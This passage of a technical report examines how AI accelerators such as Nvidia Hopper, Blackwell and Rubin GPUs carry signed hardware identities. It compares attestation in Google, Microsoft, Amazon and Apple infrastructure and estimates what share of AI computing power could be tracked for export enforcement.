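| Attestation | Device identity key | The GPU | The key that signs this GPU's reports |

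Many GPUs share the first three certificates, which is presumably why Nvidia puts them in the driver and not in every chip.

The driver is a safe enough source for the model and provisioner certificates, but a compromised driver could supply a false root with a matching chain below it. The verifier therefore discards the driver's root and uses the root certificate that came with the verification software.

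It is unclear whether Nvidia keeps a copy of each device identity key, as AMD seems to for its processors. Terms of service last modified in September (NVIDIA, 2026) allow the company to collect information about a customer's GPU, including its "device unique identity key pair". Taken literally, that would include the private key. The phrase probably means only the public key, but Nvidia does not seem to have explained it.

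### What the researchers had to infer

An H100 contains several small control processors. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. A third, SEC2, handles protected data. Their firmware is closed, so researchers could record each processor's inputs and outputs but not its internal processing.

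Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces the attestation report. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 produces it and is the only part of the GPU that can use the device identity key. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia staff said the FSP produces it. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia probably moved the function from one processor to the other as the design developed.

According to an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's forum, an external security chip starts first, if the board has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. The researchers could only suppose that the GSP checks SEC2's firmware by verifying an Nvidia signature, because the process is hidden inside the chip.

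It is also uncertain how the attestation key is derived. In 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that it came from measurements of factory-set security fuses. Their 2026 paper describes a mixture of the fused secret and firmware measurements. Both papers link the device identity certificate to the GSP's permanent start-up code, which runs before SEC2. It isn't obvious how this fits with SEC2 being the only processor that can use the identity key.

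A customer can still check a signature despite this. It matters more to anyone assessing how hard the key would be to steal, because that depends on which firmware can access it.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the hospital has rented a protected virtual machine with one H100. The verifier is a program inside that virtual machine.

1. The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce and collects the GPU's certificate chain.
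2. It replaces the root and checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upwards. It also sends requests to Nvidia's online certificate status (OCSP) service, to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of these certificates.
3. It requests a report. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU using SPDM, the protocol that BlueField-3 cards also use, and the GSP answers.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. Each record gives the type of measurement, its size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU board.
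5. The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. It confirms the nonce, and also that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.
6. It uses the version details to fetch two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file has a signature and a certificate chain of its own, so the verifier checks these too, again with its own copy of the root.
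7. It compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values.
8. If everything passes, the hospital's software can set the GPU to "ready". In confidential computing mode, the GPU cannot run workloads until someone does this, according to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the status service in step 2 as a real-time check on device identity certificates. Nvidia can therefore withdraw a single GPU's identity, which AMD can't do for a single processor with its revocation lists. Each request includes the certificate's serial number, so Nvidia could tell which GPU someone was checking. The check doesn't cover the attestation certificate, presumably because the GPU makes that one itself and Nvidia has no record of it.

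The reference values in step 6 come from Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows that anyone can download the list of files. One entry is `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, which combines the chip's code name with a driver version. The list also covers network cards and the switches that connect GPUs. A request for one of these files reveals which version the customer is running, but not which individual GPU.

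### What the measurements cover

Checking a GPU against the "driver" reference file doesn't verify the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. A developer on Nvidia's forum loaded a modified kernel module, and GPU attestation still passed. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the kernel module.

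The hospital therefore needs the processor's attestation to show that the driver is genuine. The driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, so a malicious version could leak them without affecting the GPU's own report.

A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia has a diagnostic procedure that repairs memory faults in certain Hopper GPUs. It sets fuses that permanently switch off the faulty memory channel, and the GPU still works normally, so the owner doesn't need to send it back. But the new fuse settings changed the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed with a message about mismatched measurements.

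In an advisory, NVIDIA listed five affected driver versions and told owners to upgrade. It wrote that the failures were not a security vulnerability and suggested that owners show the advisory to their security teams as confirmation.

The errors involved measurements, not certificates, so a repaired GPU could presumably still prove which unit it was. A regulator who treated every failed attestation as evidence of tampering would have suspected the owners of repaired GPUs. The attestation report would not have shown whether that suspicion was justified, because a hash reveals that something has changed but not what or why, and only Nvidia could say that this change was harmless.

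### The token and the claims that identify a GPU

The hospital can leave most of the checking to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The hospital's software sends NRAS the GPU's report and certificates, and NRAS compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a signed token. The token is a short file of claims, each giving one fact or test result.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines three versions of the token. These are the claims that describe the device itself, with values from a sample that Intel (2026) published for a machine with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper:

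| Claim | Meaning | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| `ueid` | Universal entity ID | A 48-digit number, different for each GPU |
| `hwmodel` | Hardware model | GB100 |
| `oemid` | Firmware manufacturer's ID | 5703 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-uuid` | The GPU's UUID, another unique identifier | None, since only version 1 includes it |

A register based on these tokens would have to identify each GPU by its `ueid`, because the other identifier unique to each GPU is missing from versions 2 and 3. Nvidia defines the `ueid` only as "Universal Entity Id", which leaves open how the company computes the number and whether anything could change it.

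Other claims give the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Several cover the certificates. In the sample, the device's certificate chain has an end date in the year 9999, which means no expiry, while the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027. Another claim confirms that the status service's response contained the nonce sent with the request.

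Nvidia's documentation is sometimes out of date. It defines one claim as confirming that the GPU is from the Ampere or Hopper generation, but the claim is also "true" for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample.

### The "certificate hold" warning

An issuer can revoke an X.509 certificate with the reason "certificate hold", which means it may later lift the revocation. If NRAS or the local software finds a certificate with this status, it fills in a separate warning claim in the token.

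Nvidia seems to use holds mainly for software releases. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver, and refers to a hold status for their reference values. A hospital that receives the warning should therefore look up its own combination before deciding whether to continue.

In principle, Nvidia could also put a single GPU's identity certificate on hold. This might help a regulator during an investigation, since Nvidia could restore the certificate if the owner turned out to have done nothing wrong.

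### Checking locally or through Nvidia's cloud

The verifier in the hospital example ran on the hospital's own virtual machine. Nvidia's software includes this option, and a single command checks every GPU attached to the machine. Nvidia publishes the software's source code.

A verifier that runs locally still depends on Nvidia. Intel added a local verifier to its Trust Authority service as an alternative to NRAS. Intel writes that this verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, and replaces only the request for NRAS to evaluate the evidence.

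| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The customer, or a service the customer chooses | Nvidia |
| Source of reference values | Nvidia's RIM service | Nvidia's RIM service |
| Source of certificate status | Nvidia's OCSP service | Nvidia's OCSP service |
| What Nvidia receives | Certificate serial numbers and the versions in use | The full report and certificates |
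| Effect of an NRAS outage | None on the comparison itself | No result |

The practical benefit is reliability. NRAS can respond so slowly that the verifier's nonce expires, and if NRAS is unavailable, Intel returns no token. Intel also warns that Nvidia may limit requests from customers who do not supply an access key.

A customer can reduce its contact with Nvidia further by installing Trust Outpost, Nvidia's software for keeping local copies of reference values and certificate status. Reference values for a given release rarely need to change, but certificate status goes out of date quickly. In Nvidia's published sample response, the status was valid for one day. A data centre without Internet access would have to bring in new responses daily or risk missing a recent revocation.

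Under Nvidia's terms of service, development use is free, but a company needs a paid licence to offer attestation as part of a commercial product. A company that caches Nvidia's data for its own customers must publish how often it refreshes the copies, and must not stop those customers from going to Nvidia directly. Nvidia may collect users' IP addresses along with the certificates that identify their GPUs, and promises to delete the data once it is no longer needed for running the service, security or troubleshooting.

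NVIDIA advertises its attestation services as suitable for use "from a single GPU to a global fleet". Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking a site with 100,000 GPUs through it would take 12,500 requests. That is a modest load for a computer, but a regulator would have more difficulty putting software in place that can access every GPU.

### Does this work with confidential computing mode off?

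Most GPUs run with confidential computing mode off. The mode requires a suitable processor and a protected virtual machine, and it can slow the work down. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured AI models on B200 GPUs, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. If a GPU could sign reports only in this mode, its identity would be of little use for counting chips.

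Nvidia originally offered attestation only for confidential systems, but Blackwell GPUs now support it without confidential computing mode. A library called Corelib collects the evidence by communicating directly with the GPU's firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library, the evidence includes the device's certificate chain and a signed report with firmware measurements and the verifier's nonce. The hospital's verifier used these same elements.

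It is less clear whether a Hopper GPU can supply evidence outside confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* guide for Corelib requires a Blackwell GPU. The documentation for Nvidia's main attestation software also allows evidence to come through the ordinary management library that accompanies the driver. It says that this works outside confidential computing mode on "a supported NVIDIA GPU", but doesn't list the supported GPUs. NVIDIA's *Groups*, a reference for programmers, covers evidence from Hopper onwards but does not mention the mode. A Hopper GPU has its identity key in either mode, so any obstacle would lie in the firmware or driver, and Nvidia might be able to remove it with an update. Until Nvidia states that Hopper can supply evidence outside the mode, a regulator should count on this only for Blackwell.

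On Blackwell, an inspector could supply a nonce and collect a signed answer from each GPU without asking the owner to restart the machines in another mode. The tool still needs root access, the highest level of control over the server's operating system, so the owner would have to grant that access or run the tool for the inspector.

### Blackwell and the network between GPUs

Large AI models need several GPUs working together. Within a server, Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over fast connections called NVLink, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. The connections and switches together are called the NVLink fabric.

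Hopper's confidential computing mode at first supported one GPU per virtual machine. To use several, a customer had to take all the connected GPUs in a server, an arrangement called Protected PCIe, because Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so several customers can share one server, each with a separate group of GPUs.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran tests on a server with eight B300 GPUs and two NVSwitches. The server offered 15 possible GPU groups: one of eight, two of four, four of two, and eight of one. They ran two protected virtual machines side by side, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. In another test, two customers had four GPUs each, and GPU attestation passed for both. Yin and Wang could not run work on all eight GPUs as one group because of a software fault on the host.

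When a group of GPUs is attested, each GPU still signs its own report with its own key. NRAS returns an overall result for the group and a set of claims for each GPU. The newest version of the token has an optional claim that lists a GPU's physical connections to the NVSwitches, which could help a regulator work out which GPUs are wired together. Nvidia's software can also collect evidence from the switches. Google Cloud's programming interface has separate formats for single GPUs, Protected PCIe and Blackwell-style groups.

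A customer cannot verify how the NVSwitch fabric is set up. Before the virtual machine starts, a program on the host called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into groups and loads routing tables into the NVSwitches. Yin and Wang found that the customer can check the processor's evidence, each GPU's report and whether the fabric appears healthy from inside the virtual machine. No signed evidence shows which version of Fabric Manager ran, how the cloud company configured it or where the routing tables send traffic.

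Encryption should limit the harm to confidentiality, since misdirected traffic would be unreadable. But the gap also affects anyone who wants to verify the size of a computing cluster. Eight valid reports prove that eight genuine GPUs responded, but the evidence of how they are connected depends partly on software that the machine's owner controls. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables.

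### Rubin's switch trays and Nvidia's own security chips

In Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, more of the equipment around the GPU has signed identities. NVIDIA now supports SPDM attestation in the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards. The switch chip can therefore report measurements of its own firmware, but these would not necessarily cover routing tables that the host loads afterwards.

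Nvidia has also created a new root certificate, the "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA". An intermediate authority below it is for the switch trays in Vera Rubin systems, which combine Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors. Nvidia lists four authorities below that one, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. These numbers may stand for production sites, because the authorities at the same level in the chain for the trays' TPMs belong to individual factories.

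The word "platform" suggests that these certificates identify a whole tray rather than a single chip. That would be useful for tracking, since smugglers and their customers move equipment in units of this size. But like the platform certificates for ordinary servers, the certificates might need replacing after a repair.

Some components in Nvidia's systems rely on a separate security chip, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. Nvidia lists four kinds: the baseboard management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's start-up firmware and the NVSwitches. Each security chip measures itself and the component it protects, then signs the results.

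All of these security chips come with certificates that lead to an Nvidia root, and NVIDIA (2026) writes that "alternative, non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported". Its BlueField-3 network cards, however, have spare slots where customers can store their own certificate chains. A cloud company could therefore vouch for a server's network card under its own root, but not for the parts behind these security chips.

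## Can a data-centre operator certify hardware without relying on the chipmaker?

A data-centre operator can certify hardware under its own root either by designing a security chip and putting it on its servers, or by issuing its own certificates for keys that a chipmaker has already put in a device. Both methods make the operator less dependent on the chipmaker, but an operator that buys its accelerators still relies on the chipmaker to confirm that they are genuine.

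### Google's Titan

Titan is a small security chip that Google puts on servers, network equipment and other cards. Google started designing it in 2014. An outside company packages and tests the chips, but each one gets its identity in a guarded room with nobody inside. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes the procedure:

1. A machine connects the new chip to another Titan, called the Scribe, which loads the provisioning firmware. The new chip checks Google's signature on this firmware.
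2. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
3. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a short record. It authenticates the record with a key built into its circuit design.
4. The Scribe signs the record and uploads it to a registry at Google.

The Scribe holds its signing key only in volatile memory, so anyone who unplugged the Scribe and carried it off would lose the key.

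When a server joins Google's network, Google looks up the public key of the server's Titan chip in a registry. The chip can also request a certificate from an offline authority. Several administrators must act together to issue the certificate, after checking the request against the registry (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017, *Titan in depth*). Google therefore already runs a registry of hardware identities for its own fleet.

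Google's Titan chip sits between a processor and the memory that stores the processor's start-up firmware. It keeps the processor switched off until it has checked that firmware. The server also needs a credential from Google's internal certification authority to communicate with other machines. According to Google Cloud's *Boot integrity*, Titan decrypts this credential only if the server has started approved software, so a server running unapproved software receives no work.

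Google describes these checks as internal, and doesn't seem to offer customers a way to challenge a Titan or search the registry. Titan's successor, OpenTitan, has a public design, and Nuvoton makes the first version. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to use it in data centres later in the year. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports tests of the finished chip. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenTitan protects a key, but they still need Google's records to know which chips Google owns.

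### Microsoft's Cerberus and its successors

Cerberus is Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud. Each chip has its own identity and a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority. *Project Cerberus*, an online guide to the design, says its components identify themselves through DICE, so the chip probably generates its own key.

Microsoft's Cerberus checks the firmware of the server's main processor, management controller and peripherals against a list of authorised versions. According to *Project Cerberus*, an internal service then decides whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work. Azure also uses TPMs, whose firmware comes from what Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* calls a trusted third party, so Microsoft's own checks still depend on an outside supplier.

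Microsoft tracks the identities of its servers' security chips before the servers arrive. Under Project Odyssey, suppliers upload a signed list of the security chips they have made. Microsoft can check the chips against the list as factories assemble them into boards and racks, again when the racks reach a data centre, and periodically after that. These checks are meant to catch anyone who swaps a motherboard in transit or later. The list is in a database protected by a tamper-evident ledger, so even a Microsoft administrator could not alter an entry unnoticed.

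In newer servers, Microsoft has built the root of trust into a management controller called Hydra. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* also describes Azure Boost, a separate controller that admits only systems with an approved security configuration, and the Integrated HSM, a chip that stores customers' encryption keys. Outsiders have more access to some of this equipment. Microsoft and Google helped the Open Compute Project set up a scheme in which independent firms review vendors' security and publish endorsements. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency open sourcing the Azure Integrated HSM* lists regulators and customers among those who can validate that chip cryptographically. A regulator could use this validation to check the chip's security, but not to count the GPUs installed alongside it.

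### Amazon's Nitro

Nitro is Amazon's set of cards, chips and software for running virtual machines. It takes over networking, storage and management from the server's main processor. Customers can check it through Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines split off from a larger one that the customer rents.

The Nitro hypervisor signs a report containing measurements of the enclave's software and, if the customer supplies one, a nonce. Amazon publishes the root certificate, so the hospital from the earlier examples could verify the report on its own computer. In 2025 Amazon extended this kind of report to ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs.

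The hospital would learn little about the physical server. The report and its certificates identify a virtual machine and the Amazon region it runs in, and the leaf certificate expires after about three hours. If the hospital shut down its virtual machine and rented another, it would see a new identity even if both had run on the same server. Amazon also seems to have published little about how it creates and certifies the keys in the underlying hardware. Nitro's signatures are easier for an outsider to check than Titan's but less useful for tracking hardware.

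### Apple's inspected servers

Apple's system for certifying its AI servers shows how an operator can base a certificate on more than the factory's records. But Apple also makes the chips in those servers, so the system doesn't show that an operator can certify hardware without relying on the chipmaker.

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before a server leaves the factory, Apple inventories its components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple waits until these checks are complete before it certifies keys derived from a secret inside the server's Secure Enclave,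 the part of the chip that protects its keys.

An iPhone sends data to a server only if it can validate the server's certificate. Apple also publishes the servers' software images so researchers can examine them. The researchers cannot repeat the hardware inspection, so they have to rely on Apple and its observer for that.

| Design | Where the key originates | Who certifies it | What it identifies | Who can check it |
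|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Inside the chip | Google | A server board or card | Google |
| Cerberus | Probably inside the chip | Microsoft | A server board | Microsoft |
| Nitro | Not clear from Amazon's public material | Amazon | A virtual machine or enclave | Anyone with Amazon's root certificate |
| Private Cloud Compute | Inside the Secure Enclave | Apple, after inspection | An inspected server | Apple users' devices |

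### A board's identity does not cover its GPUs

Suppose an AI server has a Titan on its motherboard and eight GPUs on a separate board. If someone removes two GPUs and sells them, the Titan can sign the next nonce as before, and its signature still identifies the motherboard and the firmware that started there.

The operator can notice the missing GPUs only if each GPU has its own identity. Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* describes a design in which every card has its own root of trust and a unique identity, and the server's main security chip collects a signed report from each card.

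Google uses a similar method for machines with several roots of trust. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, Google writes a signed policy for each machine, listing the unique hardware identity, expected firmware and position of every root of trust. Google updates its hardware record when a technician replaces a part. Before sending work to the machine, the scheduling service challenges every root of trust and compares the answers with the policy, so a card swapped without permission would fail. Google notes that most failures come from faulty software updates.

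The policy also lists the root certificate for each of these identities, and Google Cloud recommends that each chain end at the manufacturer of that root of trust, which for an Nvidia GPU is Nvidia. Google can decide which GPU belongs in which slot, but it relies on the vendor for evidence that the GPU is genuine.

A better security chip on the motherboard would not free an operator from relying on the chipmaker. An attacker with access to the board can tamper with the slow connection between Titan, Google's security chip, and the firmware memory. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes how Google therefore pairs Titan with Caliptra, a root of trust inside the processor package that is harder to bypass. Google can specify Caliptra in chips it designs itself, but for a GPU it buys, only the GPU's designer can put a root of trust inside the package.

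### Putting the operator's certificate on the vendor's key

An operator that cannot add its own key to a GPU or network card may still be able to certify a key that is already there. The Open Compute Project has a draft specification for doing so, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. One attraction is that an operator with equipment from ten vendors could check all of it against one root.

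CHIPS Alliance has applied the draft to Caliptra. These are the main steps in CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots*:

1. The operator checks the new device with the vendor's certificate chain.
2. It chooses one of the device's keys and asks for a certificate request, supplying a nonce.
3. The device returns the request inside a signed envelope.
4. The operator checks the envelope and issues a certificate for the key.
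5. It writes the certificate into its own slot on the device and reads it back to make sure that it was stored correctly.

From then on, a verifier can ask for the operator's certificate instead of the vendor's.

The envelope fixes a weakness in SPDM's ordinary certificate request. The device signs an ordinary request only with the key that needs a certificate. This proves that someone has the private key, but a laptop could produce such a request too. In the draft, the device also computes

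σ = Sign(*ak*, (*R*, *A*, *N*))

where *ak* is an attestation key that the operator can already trace to the vendor's root, *R* is the request, *A* lists the kinds of input that went into the new key, and *N* is the nonce. The signature links the uncertified key to a device that the vendor has certified, much as credential activation does in a TPM.

Some devices have keys that they cannot use to sign a request. The draft lets these devices fill the request's own signature field with zeros, because the envelope is still signed. The operator then has no direct proof that the device can use the new key, and must trust that the device's firmware put the right public key in the request.

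### Which key to certify, and for whom

Caliptra lets an operator choose among three keys. The choice determines when the certificate stops working.

| Key | What disables the operator's certificate | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Local device identity | New owner randomness in the fuses | Recognising the device for years |
| First mutable code alias | The above, or a change to the first changeable code or the owner's settings | Making sure that these stay as they were at enrolment |
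| Runtime alias | The above, or a runtime firmware update | Approving one exact firmware version |

An operator that keeps an inventory would probably choose the local device identity, because the other two would require new certificates after updates. A tenant might prefer the first mutable code alias, so that the tenant's certificate stops matching if the cloud company changes that code.

The draft allows several parties to own certificates on one device. In Caliptra's default layout, slot 0 holds the vendor's chain, which nobody can overwrite. Slot 1 is unused, slot 2 is for the owner and slot 3 is for a tenant. A hospital that rented a whole device could install its own certificate in slot 3 and recognise that device later without relying on the cloud company's root.

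The device has to control who writes to these slots. Otherwise, CHIPS Alliance warns, an attacker could install a false certificate, shut out the rightful owner or wear out the device's memory with repeated writes. Caliptra therefore requires separate credentials from the owner and the tenant. The developers considered having operators install certificates in a secure room and then lock the device, but that would have made the device hard to transfer to a new owner. A regulator should therefore expect the certificate in slot 2 to change when a device is sold, and should use the vendor's identity in slot 0 to track the device between owners.

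### The unwritten parts of the draft

In a copy from January 2026, the contributors to the Open Compute Project draft had marked four parts as still to do:

- how an operator finds out which keys a device has
- the details of writing a certificate to the device
- the details of requesting a particular certificate during attestation
- how any of this works with confidential computing

They had also put revocation outside the draft's scope.

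Fabrizio Damato of AMD has proposed text for some of the gaps. In May 2026, *device-identity-provisioning* (Damato, 2026) proposed letting an operator request key number 0, which no real key uses, to get a signed list of the device's keys and the inputs to each. A reviewer pointed out that an example gave the wrong input for the initial device identity, which comes from the device secret, not from the first changeable code. The proposal was still under review in June. An earlier proposal, *Device Identity Provisioning* (fdamato, 2025), would expand the provisioning steps and was still open in March 2026.

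CHIPS Alliance has filled several of these gaps for Caliptra, for example with a command that shows who owns each slot. Vendors with other designs could fill them differently, and an operator would then need separate enrolment software for each vendor. The common specification should prevent this, among other things.

### How much trust in the chipmaker remains?

According to the draft, an operator still has to trust the vendor's certificates when it enrols a device. The draft calls this trust "point-in-time", meaning that it need not continue after the operator has issued its own certificate.

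Suppose an operator enrols 1,000 network cards in January, and in March a thief steals the vendor's signing key. The thief can now create false cards with valid vendor certificates. Verifiers that accept only the operator's root will reject the false cards, because the operator never certified their keys. The 1,000 existing cards keep working. But when another 500 cards arrive in April, the vendor's certificates no longer show which are genuine. The operator needs other evidence, such as a signed list that the supplier made before the theft or a technician's direct connection to each card.

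The operator also relies on the vendor to make sound silicon and supply the firmware's reference values. A vendor that kept a copy of the device secret may be able to compute the key the operator certified, unless the device mixes in randomness from its owner, as Caliptra does.

The operator therefore gains limited independence from the vendor. After enrolment, it can recognise a particular device without the vendor's help, even if someone later compromises the vendor's certification authority.

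An operator could get part of this benefit for today's Nvidia GPUs without spare certificate slots. It could sign a certificate for the GPU's public device identity key and keep the certificate in its own database. A modified verifier would check that certificate against the operator's root, then use the device identity key to check the GPU's attestation certificate. The operator would still need Nvidia's certificate chain at enrolment to establish that the key belongs to a real GPU.

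### When the operator is the one being checked

Operators designed these systems to protect their data centres from other people. The threats Google Cloud lists are rogue employees with access to the machines or software, and outside attackers. In export enforcement, the suspect may be the company that owns the chips.

An operator that controls the root can certify any key. It could issue 10,000 certificates for keys that exist only in software, so that smuggled GPUs appear to still be in the building. It could also leave a hall of servers out of its registry. Every signature would still verify, because a certificate under the operator's root shows only that the operator vouches for the key.

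Some of the operators' precautions would make such fraud harder. Microsoft's suppliers sign their own lists of security chips, so an inspector could compare these with Microsoft's records. The inspector could also use the ledger to detect later changes to an entry, but not to confirm that the entry was true when someone made it. Apple's outside observer might notice a missing server during the inspection, but only if Apple sent the server through it.

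A regulator checking that a GPU is genuine would do better to use the vendor's certificate chain, because the vendor is a different company from the one under suspicion. The operator's certificate could add a signed statement, missing from the vendor's chain, that a named company has accepted a particular device into its fleet. An operator could give a regulator these statements as an inventory, and if it lied, it would at least have signed a false record. There would be no such record for chips that a smuggler never enrolled.

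## Which AI accelerators in use carry signed identities?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards carry vendor-signed certificates. They made up nearly two thirds of the AI computing power that the largest chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. For most of the rest, it is unclear whether anyone other than the chip's maker or operator could verify its identity.

### Coverage by product

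In the table, "ordinary operation" means that confidential computing mode is off. A question mark means it is unclear whether the chip has the feature. The chip may still have a key that its maker describes only in manuals for customers or uses only inside its own data centres.

| Accelerator | Unique key | Published root | Outsider can verify | Ordinary operation | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
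| Nvidia A100 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Nvidia's software names the A100's generation, Ampere |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Attestation works in confidential computing mode |
| Nvidia H20 | Yes | Probably | Probably | ? | A slower Hopper chip made for China |
| Nvidia Blackwell (data centre) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia's Corelib library |
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | Probably | Probably | ? | Successor to Blackwell |
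| Nvidia workstation and consumer cards | ? | ? | Often not | ? | Tenants often cannot request a report |
| AMD Instinct, MI300 onwards | ? | ? | ? | ? | The certificates for AMD's EPYC processors do not cover it |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Intel's PCK certificates cover its processors |
| Google TPU | ? | ? | ? | ? | Google has committed to Caliptra for its own chips, but named no models |
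| Amazon Trainium | ? | ? | ? | ? | Amazon's Nitro reports identify a virtual machine |
| Microsoft Maia | ? | ? | ? | ? | Microsoft has made the same commitment as Google |
| Huawei Ascend | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |

It is unclear whether the A100s in ordinary data centres have certified keys. The claim in NVIDIA's tokens that names Ampere alongside Hopper suggests only that the software may accept a report from some Ampere GPUs. The claim's definition leaves out Ada, the generation of the L40, a cheaper data-centre card that NVIDIA sold alongside the H100. But the definition is out of date on Blackwell, so the omission is weak evidence about the L40.

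The front page of Nvidia's certificate site lists root certificate downloads for only two products, the network devices BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7. So an inspector who wants a second copy of the GPU root to compare with the one in Nvidia's verification software should ask Nvidia for it directly.

Workstation and consumer cards matter because small cloud companies rent them out for AI work. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, write that many of these cards give a tenant no way to request a vendor-signed report. A tenant's inability to request a report does not show whether the chip contains a key.

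Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so they have less reason to publish a root certificate. Google challenges some parts to prove their identity before it sends work to a machine. These may include its TPUs (tensor processing units), but a check that only Google can run doesn't help a regulator.

### What share of computing power has a signed identity?

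Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates chip sales from company revenue, prices and disclosures. It measures them in H100 equivalents (H100e), based on each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100's. Epoch estimates that the chipmakers it tracks have sold about 20 million H100e in total, more than half of them in 2025.

Most of the inputs for the next table come from Epoch AI. It estimates that 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs had been sold by October 2025. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates a Blackwell GPU in its rack-sized systems at about 5,000 trillion, or 2.5 H100e.

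US export rules rate chips by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the H20 is rated 2,368. That equals 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. Analysts counted about 1 million H20s in 2024. Sales of $4.6 billion in 2025, at roughly $11,400 per chip, add about 400,000.

For November and December 2025, the table uses two thirds of the 2.96 million H100e that Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives for Nvidia's shipments in the whole quarter. The table counts all of these shipments as Blackwell, although some were Hopper.

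| Chips | Calculation | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54M × 2.5 + 1.97M | 8.3M | 42% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H20 | 4.3M + 1.4M × 0.15 | 4.5M | 23% |
| **All with a signed identity** | | **12.8M** | **64%** |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4M ÷ 1.5 | 0.9M | 5% |
| Huawei Ascend, 2024 and 2025 | 0.18M + 0.53M | 0.7M | 4% |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 135,000 × 0.26 | 0.04M | 0.2% |
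| Google TPU, AMD Instinct, Nvidia A100 and others | Remainder | 5.5M | 27% |

The percentages do not add up exactly because of rounding. The remainder also includes Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip sold to China until October 2023, so these figures slightly understate the share of accelerators with an identity.

If a regulator needs an identity that works in ordinary operation, it can be certain only of Blackwell's 42 per cent. Hopper's 23 per cent would have to run in confidential computing mode, unless Nvidia confirmed that the mode isn't necessary.

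These estimates are rough. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round figures of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, which would raise the total share to 68 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. If the Nvidia figure is right but the other 7.2 million H100e should be 1.5 times larger, the share with an identity would be 12.8 ÷ 23.6, or 54 per cent. If the other figure should be 1.5 times smaller, the share would be 73 per cent.

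Epoch AI also leaves out several makers, including Intel, Microsoft and Meta, whose chips together probably provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Counting them could lower the central estimate from 64 to 58 per cent. Intel is unlikely to affect the estimate much, since it missed a $500 million sales target for Gaudi in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in 2025.

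A chip model's share of computing power can also differ from its share of chips. The 1.4 million H20s provide about 1 per cent of the total computing power, and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provide more than four times as much, but a register would need the same number of entries for both models.

### How the share is changing

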